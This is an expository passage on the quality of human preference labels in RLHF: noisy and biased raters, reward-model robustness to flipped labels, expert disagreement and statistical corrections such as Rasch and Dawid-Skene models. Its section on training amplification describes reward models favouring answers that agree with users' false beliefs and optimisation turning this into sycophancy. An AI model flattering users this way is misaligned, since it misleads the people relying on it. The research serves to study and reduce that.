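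The two primed groups differed (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, conventionally a small effect. Ignoring ties, a random person from the higher-scoring group would score higher than a random person from the other about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from a control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels could be larger or smaller. In simulations, wrong beliefs about an agent's abilities lowered its final performance.

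Raters' working conditions may also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement will not remove this kind of bias. For example, if everyone on a project works the same long shift, tired raters may all start to favour whichever answer is easier to read.

### What random errors do to a reward model

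Wu also trained two kinds of reward model on the helpful-and-harmless dataset after flipping some of its labels at random. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% flipped, the smaller model still picked the right answer more than 61% of the time. The average gap between its scores was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

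The flip formula predicts much of this. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips don't change that order. The formula puts the halving point at 25% for very close pairs, 22% when careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, and 15% when they choose it 95% of the time. The smaller model's halving point fell within that range, while the larger model was more robust.

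Accuracy alone can therefore hide a serious loss. Wu used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. By that measure, choosing among answers helped less as the flip rate rose, and not at all at 50%. Yet every damaged model's own scores rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. Because the original human labels are also imperfect, the test measures departure from the original reward model rather than a loss of true quality.

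Something similar happened by accident with UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. According to Wu, correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

Errors on close pairs do more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed those with the largest gaps. Raters are more likely to waver on close pairs, so uniform random flips may understate the effect of real mistakes. But Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, and real raters would get some of them right.

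Some biases in reward models don't come from raters. Flipping half the labels at random removes all the information in them, but when a reward model was trained on such labels, its scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, up from 0.16 with the original labels. This bias must therefore come from the network or the training method.

Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in their training data. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the rejected response, which reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

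### How training amplifies a bias

The last stage of training can make a small bias much larger. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability times exp(βr), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward score, and β is larger when developers set a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

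Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the starting model's answers agree with it. When answers are otherwise equal, raters prefer the one that agrees 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. With β = 1, 60% of the trained model's answers will agree with the user. With β = 5 the share is 88%, and with β = 10 it is 98%. The trained model will agree less often if the starting model rarely does. If only 1% of the starting model's answers agree, β = 5 raises the share to about 7%.

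The effect of weak training on sycophancy depends on the average gap in scores between agreeing and correcting answers, not simply on how often agreement wins. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine possible corrections 55% of the time, but beats a tenth, especially good correction only 5% of the time. The average gap still favours correction, by about 0.11, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so weak training would reduce sycophancy.

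Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

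The experiment supports the amplification account, but it doesn't show that the bias came from raters. A reward model that can't identify the right answer might favour agreement even if its raters never did. The evidence that tone affects trained models is also tentative. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs had similar quality ratings. But the models differed in other ways, including their training data.

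Amplification applies equally to accuracy and anything else raters reward. This helps explain how noisy labels can produce a good model. Random flips shrink small gaps by a nearly constant factor, much as a lower β would, so developers can partly compensate by loosening the penalty. This doesn't work for a bias towards length, because loosening the penalty strengthens the bias too.

### Whether high agreement makes better training data

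In the summarisation study described earlier, Gooding and Mansoor found that a reward model was more accurate when trained on pairs with a mix of agreement levels than when trained only on pairs that raters agreed about. A random sample did nearly as well, probably because its spread of agreement was similar. The benefit carried over when each reward model was used to train a small summarising model. The mixed set led to the highest scores for overlap with reference summaries, and the low-agreement set led to the lowest.

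The mixed set did better on relevance but worse on factual consistency when Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. For relevance, the correlation was 0.74 with the mixed set and 0.51 with the high-agreement set. For factual consistency, it was 0.35 with the mixed set and 0.75 with the high-agreement set. A developer who cares most about factual errors might therefore prefer the high-agreement pairs. The study covers only summarisation, so these differences may not hold elsewhere.

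Easy pairs alone are not enough, partly because they provide little information. Liu and colleagues set out the standard result that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater chooses a given answer, multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the answers' features. The first factor is 0.16 when 80% of raters would choose the same answer, but about 0.01 when 99% would. It peaks at 0.25 for evenly split pairs, but many of these compare nearly identical answers, so the second term is small. Wu's experiment also suggests that close pairs have a large influence on the reward model, so they are valuable if labelled correctly but harmful if not.

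### The case for imperfect labels

Models trained on labels with all these faults have been very useful. Liu and colleagues credit RLHF with a central role in landmark models such as InstructGPT. InstructGPT's raters often disagreed with one another, yet people preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on NVIDIA's labels also produced the large gain on Arena Hard described earlier. This evidence is partly circular, because raters with similar habits judged InstructGPT and an AI model judges Arena Hard. But a shared taste for length or confidence is unlikely to explain improvements that people notice across so many tasks.

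Some apparent biases may also be reasonable. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write cautiously, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%, so a rater who marks down cautious answers will often be marking down unhelpful ones. They also found factual errors in 18.6% of outputs written in complex language and 25.0% of those written simply. A rater who trusted complex language would have been right slightly more often than not, though the samples were small.

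The evidence on whether longer answers are less accurate is mixed. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites several studies in which errors became more common later in a text or as outputs grew longer, and one in which longer descriptions contained no more invented details. A longer answer can still contain more correct information even if a larger share of its claims are wrong, so a rater who prefers it may be judging usefulness well while misjudging accuracy.

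## Is disagreement between raters error or a real difference?

Suppose a user asks when Malaysia became independent. One answer gives 1957, the other gives 1963, and four raters split evenly between them. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a question with two acceptable answers. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

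The split has at least four possible explanations, and the recorded votes would be the same under each. Some raters may have made a mistake, such as misreading a date. The question may be ambiguous, since "Malaysia" could mean today's federation or the country that preceded it. The raters may understand the criterion differently, if one takes "better" to mean more accurate and another closer to what the user expects. Or they may have different values. For example, a rater from Sabah might object to an answer that treats the history of the peninsula as the history of the whole country.

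### When "helpful" means two things

Measurement invariance means that a question or scale has the same meaning for everyone who answers it. Suppose a user has just failed a third driving test. Answer A lists common faults and ways to practise, while answer B sympathises and encourages the user to try again. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose A, and one who takes it to mean supportive will choose B.

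Consistency checks cannot detect that two raters understand "helpful" differently, because both may repeat every choice when they see the pairs again. Comparing their labels would reveal a disagreement but not its cause. Their labels would differ in the same way if they agreed on what "helpful" means but one cared more about information and the other more about comfort.

Psychologists usually test for invariance at three levels, as *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire* explains for a questionnaire on children's mental health. Suppose two groups of raters score answers for accuracy, clarity and warmth, and developers treat all three scores as signs of helpfulness. Configural invariance means that the same scores reflect helpfulness in both groups. Metric invariance means that each score is also related to helpfulness equally strongly in both groups. Scalar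 invariance means that both groups also give equal scores to equally helpful answers. If the only difference is that one group marks warmth more harshly, only scalar invariance fails. If warmth has nothing to do with helpfulness for one group, configural invariance fails, and according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, researchers then cannot compare the groups' overall scores.

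Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such failures with factor analysis, interviews or differential item functioning, which involves matching people with similar overall scores and finding items they still score differently. This might show that two groups agree about most answers but disagree about those that are warm and say little. The two statistical methods only compare raters with one another, so if every rater reads "helpful" as "informative" when the designers meant "supportive", probably only interviews would reveal the problem.

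Developers could also ask raters separately which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. If the two raters agree on both questions, their original disagreement was about what "helpful" includes or how to weigh its parts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a model might reasonably adapt to users with different values, but that developers should improve a question if raters interpret it differently.

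### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts agree in a field where bad advice can be fatal. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with mental health problems and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria, without knowing which model wrote it. The psychiatrists used a shared rubric that described each score, and before scoring they spent 90 minutes discussing it and comparing practice ratings.

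Agreement was poor on every criterion. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and psychologists conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor.

| Criterion | ICC | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
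| Seriousness of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The boundaries criterion covers whether an answer is clear about the model's limitations and recommends professional help when needed. Its alpha was −0.203, which means the raters agreed less than expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although their scores never moved in opposite directions. A constant gap fits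 these results better, because Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5. The ICC was also slightly positive, so the raters' scores had a weak tendency to rise and fall together.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the most dangerous cases. On average, their scores differed from the mean of the three by 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues describe these topics as the most disputed, although the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ADHD had the lowest figure of the ten categories, and comparing against an extreme makes a chance difference more likely.

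In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and objected to safe answers so cold that the user might close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. For boundaries, Rater A required only that an answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

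Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled. They doubt that more discussion would resolve it, because there may be no correct answer to find ("There's no blood test for a good response," as Rater B put it) and because someone would have to abandon a clinical philosophy.

### Were the differences principled?

When a rater gives 92% of answers the same score and can state the rule behind it, random mistakes cannot explain the scores. The rater's disagreement with others is systematic, but it isn't necessarily based on a principle.

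The rubric may have caused much of the disagreement on boundaries. A score of 2 means an answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 3 means a partial disclaimer and mild overstepping. No score describes an answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. Rater C, who was surprised by how few answers contained a disclaimer, may have given such answers a 2 because the disclaimer was missing, while Rater A may have scored them higher because they didn't overstep. Separate questions about disclaimers and overstepping would probably have brought their scores closer. If the two psychiatrists still disagreed about whether a disclaimer should be compulsory, that would be better evidence of a difference in values.

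The harm scores do not fit the interviews well either. Jafari and colleagues write that Rater C saw the most potential harm, and they treat this as part of a coherent, demanding outlook. But in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 were the most favourable of the three, unless Rater C read the scale backwards. Rater B scored harm most strictly, even though Rater A was the safety-first rater.

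The study had only one rater per outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from the effects of the rater's other traits. Rater C might mark empathy harshly for reasons unrelated to culture. The interviews are weak evidence of what caused the ratings because they came afterwards, and the researchers analysed them specifically to explain the numerical patterns. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can fluently justify choices they never made. The psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

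Jafari and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the study an existence proof that needs replication. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook, record their outlooks before they rated anything, and check whether those who shared an outlook agreed more with one another than with the rest.

A much larger medical dataset suggests that missing information also contributes to disagreement. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians judged whether models' answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the prompt was unclear or lacked information, compared with 13.4%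 when the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% when there was neither kind. Perhaps medical uncertainty added little disagreement because physicians easily agree that an answer should admit it.

These results don't rule out differences in clinical outlook. An outlook that affects only certain cases, such as those involving suicide, would be part of the 81.8% of variance that neither the physician nor the criterion explained, and would not appear as general leniency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate such views from momentary lapses. The three categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

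### A model of where labels come from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework for separating the causes of disagreement. The first version assumes that every item has one true value:

label = true value + item difficulty + rater tendency + passing noise

Item difficulty is error that the item causes in everyone who judges it. Rater tendency is a person's stable habit across items, and passing noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. Suppose an answer deserves a 4 for helpfulness. It contains a mistake that most people miss, which adds 0.5 to its score. A harsh rater takes off 1, and a moment's inattention takes off another 0.5, so the recorded score is 3.

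For labels that are categories, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", the sum of the same parts determines the probability of a correct label. On the S-shaped curve used in the Bradley-Terry model, a sum of 2 gives an 88% chance of a correct label. An item hard enough to lower the sum to 0 would reduce that chance to 50%.

In the second version, each rater has their own true value for each item:

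rater's true value = shared value + rater's own interpretation

Raters can be wrong by their own standards. In one of the researchers' examples, two raters both consider sarcasm offensive, but one makes an error by consistently missing it in "Whatever you say, boss." If two raters consistently disagree about "You're being ridiculous" because they have different thresholds for offence, both may be labelling it correctly by their own standards.

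Researchers can distinguish a rater's own interpretation from passing noise only by having that rater label the same item more than once. Even then, they need outside evidence, such as a fact-check, to find an error that every rater makes.

### The test on VariErr

Chew and colleagues tried the framework on VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences that four people labelled. For each pair, the raters decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choice in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing whose it was.

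The researchers first assumed that each item had one true label, which they took to be the label whose explanations raters had accepted most often. They treated departures from that label as errors, which varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than between raters (0.30). The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. But the researchers had defined an item as ambiguous if raters accepted more than one label for it, so a strong link between ambiguity and error was almost guaranteed. Their estimate of noise that changes from one occasion to the next is also doubtful, because they scored the same labels in two ways instead of collecting labels on two occasions.

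They then counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. By this measure, errors showed almost no variation between items (0.05) and a great deal between raters (1.19). Raters were also somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. This is the best evidence in the study that some disagreements were not slips, because raters still stood by their reasoning two months later.

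Chew and colleagues propose a way to tell whether raters share one truth or have their own, based on how they judge one another's labels. It divides the variation in whether labels are accepted into four parts, which come from the item, the rater who gave the label, the rater who judged it and the particular pairing of those two raters. If there is one truth and some items are simply hard, the part from items should be by far the largest. If raters have their own truths, the parts from labelling raters and pairings should be much larger than the part from items, because like-minded people will accept each other's reasoning.

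The variances were 0.94 for items, 0.02 for labelling raters, 1.16 for judging raters and 0.23 for pairings. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but by their own criteria the result is unclear, since the variance for items was much larger than for labelling raters or pairings. The largest variance was for judging raters, some of whom were stricter than others. Differences in strictness could also explain why some people rejected more of their own labels. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own labels, so part of the pairing effect may come from people agreeing with themselves. Chew and colleagues describe the diagnostic as evidence for individual truths, not proof, and note that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences.

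VariErr also tests language inference, not preference. A written explanation can expose a faulty inference, but a rater who likes long answers may find another rater's reason for choosing a short one sensible. To adapt the test to preference labels, developers would need to ask separately whether the reason fits the stated criterion and whether the rater judging it shares the preference.

### What raters disagree about in preference data

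In *Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024, Zhang and colleagues classified the apparent causes of split votes in two preference datasets. They read pairs on which raters had chosen different answers, leaving out those where every rater had declared a tie or only a slight preference. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Class | Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
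| Task | Unclear request | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
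| Refusal | Safety | Whether to suggest physical discipline for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | The model's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | A wrong algorithm for a mathematical task | 14% | 24% |

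Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. But they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately on what the causes were (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Two answers to the same prompt often differ in length, so a difference in length may not be why the raters disagreed.

The error category in this research covers errors in the answers, such as invented facts, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the research as evidence that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. Some raters may have missed an error in an answer, while others noticed it and thought it unimportant. The method cannot count accidental clicks by raters, because they leave no trace in the text.

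Some split votes may not reflect serious disagreement. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants about 107 prompts on local topics, each with three answers. Three participants judged the answers to each prompt, marking each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, so they could accept all three or none. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. If the participants had had to choose one answer, their votes might have split between answers that most of them found acceptable.

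Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, so the observed 79% doesn't show that each accepted answer represents a distinct, legitimate viewpoint. The participants' written reasons are more informative. For example, on the question of using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business norms. Someone can accept both answers and still prefer one, so developers who want to measure both acceptability and preference need to ask about each separately.

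### Correct the label, repair the question or keep the difference

A split vote may reflect rater error or a real difference between raters. Each calls for a different response, and developers can often test which one applies by going back to the same raters.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The rater changes the label on a second look, or a fact-check contradicts it | Correct the label |
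| Ambiguous item | Raters agree once they have the missing detail | Clarify the prompt, or record that both answers fit |
| Different understanding of the criterion | Raters agree once the developers define it or split it in two | Repair the question and collect new labels |
| Different values | Raters understand the question in the same way and repeatedly disagree | Keep both labels |

A minority label alone is not evidence of a mistake, because the minority may be the only raters who noticed a false claim. If the label is meant to record the rater's own preference, only a slip such as a misclick needs correcting.

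*FactPICO* (2024), which evaluated the accuracy of plain-language medical summaries, reports that its evaluators agreed poorly at first and that clearer instructions helped. The evaluators still disagreed about how the summaries described patients and outcomes, so they discussed disputed examples. Agreement then improved even on documents they had not discussed, which suggests that they had been interpreting the questions differently and had now agreed on what they meant.

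When raters disagree because their values differ, averaging their scores can misrepresent all of them. Rater A gave one answer a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gave it a 2, for an average of 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a mildly overbearing answer with a partial disclaimer, which may match neither psychiatrist's view of the answer. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating, then storing it with their scores.

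A reward model can preserve some information about rater disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often favoured one answer in a pair about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each answer and was better at identifying pairs that divided raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a reward model whose predicted scores for an answer more often formed separate clusters when raters had disagreed strongly about it.

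Developers who keep both labels must still decide what the trained model should do, since each answer either includes a disclaimer or leaves it out. For a crisis hotline, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook suits that service. They concede that this doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, because there is no way to know whether the next user is casually curious or in acute crisis.

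## Can raters' habits be estimated and corrected, and how many raters are needed?

Some differences between raters are steady enough to estimate. If one rater scores every answer about a point lower than everyone else, developers can work out the gap and add it back to that rater's scores. The best-known correction comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to keep a student's essay grade from depending on who marked it.

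### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model treats each score as the result of four things:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives an output the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. The logarithm of their ratio is the log-odds, measured in logits. Each output has a quality, each rater has a severity, and each criterion has a difficulty, which is higher if outputs rarely score well on it. Each step between adjacent scores has its own threshold, since moving from 4 to 5 may take more quality than moving from 3 to 4.

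Suppose a summary has a quality of 3, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 1.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the log-odds are 3 − 0.5 − 0 − 1.5 = 1, so this rater is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 5 as a 4. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

As with the Bradley-Terry model, software fits this model by searching for the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the recorded scores most probable.

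A simplified example in points shows how correcting for severity can change a ranking. Two raters score the same 20 summaries on four criteria, and the harsh rater's averages are one point below those of a colleague of average severity. The harsh rater then gives output A an average of 5, and the colleague gives output B an average of 5.5. Adding one point to correct for the harsh rater's severity raises A to 6, above B. The full model corrects for severity in logits, so the same severity can lower a score by a whole point in the middle of the scale but by almost nothing at the top, where even harsh raters give a flawless summary full marks.

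### Why raters must share items

The correction in this example depends on the 20 shared summaries. If the harsh rater had scored only outputs from one system and the colleague only outputs from another, a one-point gap could equally mean that the rater was harsh or that the system was worse. The same problem prevented Wang and colleagues from explaining the difference between their two vendors.

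Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five raters per output, but warn that this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never score the same material. The overlap can be indirect. If the first rater shares items with the second, and the second with the third, the statistical model can compare the first with the third. A project can also have many raters score a small common set. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) describe in *Rating the Raters*, contains 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 people. Its measurement scale depends on 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people.

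Even when raters share items, the model can be wrong about them. In its standard form it assumes that each rater's severity stays the same from one output to the next, that all raters are equally consistent, and that the criteria all reflect one underlying quality. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes the first two assumptions and lets severity drift over time, as it might when a rater gets tired.

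Niu, Bradley and colleagues found in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that this last assumption can fail for safety ratings. They used 100 conversations from DICES, a public dataset in which people judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Five raters had each answered six questions about every conversation, on topics such as bias and misinformation. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits, so the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 12 times the most severe rater's. High scores meant more harm, so the most "severe" rater reported the least harm. Each rater was reasonably consistent by their own standard, but the answers to the six questions did not form a single scale of harm. A rater may be quick to report bias but slow to report misinformation, and a single severity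 estimate would misrepresent both habits.

Users of the Rasch model normally respond to such a result by questioning the criteria or the raters. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition requires data to fit the model, whereas most statisticians would look for a model that fits the data better. (Whether a good fit shows that raters are measuring anything is a philosophical question.)

The thresholds provide another check, because each step up the scale should require more of the property than the last. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate hate speech, the thresholds for violence, genocide and dehumanisation were out of order. The models still agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed that the scale was working badly. The corpus's creators had earlier reduced the five possible answers about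 genocide to two after finding that human raters did not use the five as intended.

### Fifteen raters and nineteen summarising systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to scores from OpenAI's summarisation project. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Only 371 summaries had scores from at least two raters. For these summaries, quadratic-weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. The researchers attribute these low figures to the large number of 7s, which leaves little variation for raters to agree about. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

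Their version of the Rasch model gives each rater a separate set of thresholds as well as a severity. The thresholds capture centrality, the habit of avoiding both ends of a scale. A rater with widely spaced thresholds needs a large change in quality before moving away from the middle scores. Most of the 15 raters had severities near zero, while three were usually lenient and three usually harsh. Rater 10 was both harsh and strongly inclined to give middle scores.

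The ranking changed when the researchers adjusted for these habits. Of the language models, T5 had the highest average score, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with RLHF. After adjustment, two RLHF models ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them, and that harsh raters, including Rater 10, had lowered the leading RLHF model's score.

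Part of the change was unrelated to raters. Fitting a simpler model, which converts scores to logits but has no rater terms, was enough to move the RLHF model from third place to second.

Differences in severity also seem unlikely to explain the rest. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was harsh throughout would have lowered all 19 sources' scores about equally. The ranking could change if some sources had an unusual mix of raters, or if a rater was harsher on some sources than on others. But harshness towards one source may reflect the rater's opinion of it, and correcting for that would remove part of what the rater was asked to judge.

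Another problem is that the researchers fitted the model separately for each source, because they could not get a joint version to work. Suppose two raters score a system's summaries and both are a point too harsh. Their scores for that system agree perfectly, so the harshness can't be detected from those scores alone. Their scores for other systems would reveal it, but a separate fit does not use them. Each fit also has its own zero point, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not explain how they made the 19 sets of results comparable.

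They call the analysis a proof of concept, and it has no outside standard for checking whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the raw one. A new, larger panel could score the same summaries, and the better ranking should be closer to the new panel's. That would show only that the ranking is reproducible, because the new raters might share the old ones' tastes. For factual accuracy, researchers could go further by planting errors in some summaries and checking whether the raw or adjusted scores better distinguish those summaries from the rest.

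### What cancels in a pairwise choice

If a rater is equally severe on both answers, that severity doesn't affect which one they choose, so developers who collect only pairwise choices don't need to correct for it. Developers who collect scores for single answers may need to.

Differences in how raters weigh the criteria do not cancel out. Suppose answer A deserves a 6 for accuracy and a 3 for clarity, and answer B deserves a 4 for accuracy and a 6 for clarity.

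| Weight on accuracy | Weight on clarity | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 5.1 | 4.6 | A |
| 40% | 60% | 4.2 | 5.2 | B |

Taking a point off every total leaves both raters' choices unchanged. No single adjustment for severity can reconcile the two raters, because they agree about each answer's accuracy and clarity but disagree about how much those qualities should count. Severity that applies only to some answers can change a choice. For example, a rater who takes two points off every refusal may choose differently when only one answer is a refusal.

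### Estimating error rates without knowing the right answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which dealt with errors in patient records, presents a method for estimating how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the right answers. The method assumes that every item has one true category and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label to items in each category.

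The calculation can start by treating the majority label on each item as correct and estimating each rater's error rates against those labels. It then uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each category is for each item, which gives accurate raters more weight. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the majority is probably wrong. To make it concrete, suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and three raters check them:

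| Rater | Chance of flagging an unsafe answer | Chance of flagging a safe answer | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

If the answer is unsafe, the probability of these three labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of answers that are unsafe gives 0.00975. If the answer is safe, the probability of the labels is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by the 80% of answers that are safe gives 0.0768. The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters flagged it. This probability is low partly because unsafe answers are rare. If half of all answers were unsafe, it would be 34%, still below one-half because the third rater misses so few unsafe answers.

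The method can also handle poor raters. A rater who flags 90% of answers, whether or not they are safe, has no effect on the result. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that most of the others are reliable. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many poor raters, the method can't tell correct labels from wrong ones.

A more common danger for preference labels is that raters share a habit. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the key assumption is that one rater's errors are unrelated to another's once the true category is fixed. Suppose three of five raters always pick the longer answer, which is the more helpful one in 60% of pairs. The other two judge helpfulness and are right 90% of the time. Because the first three always agree, the calculation will rate them as almost perfect. The two careful raters match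 them on only 58% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so it will rate the careful raters as hardly better than guessers.

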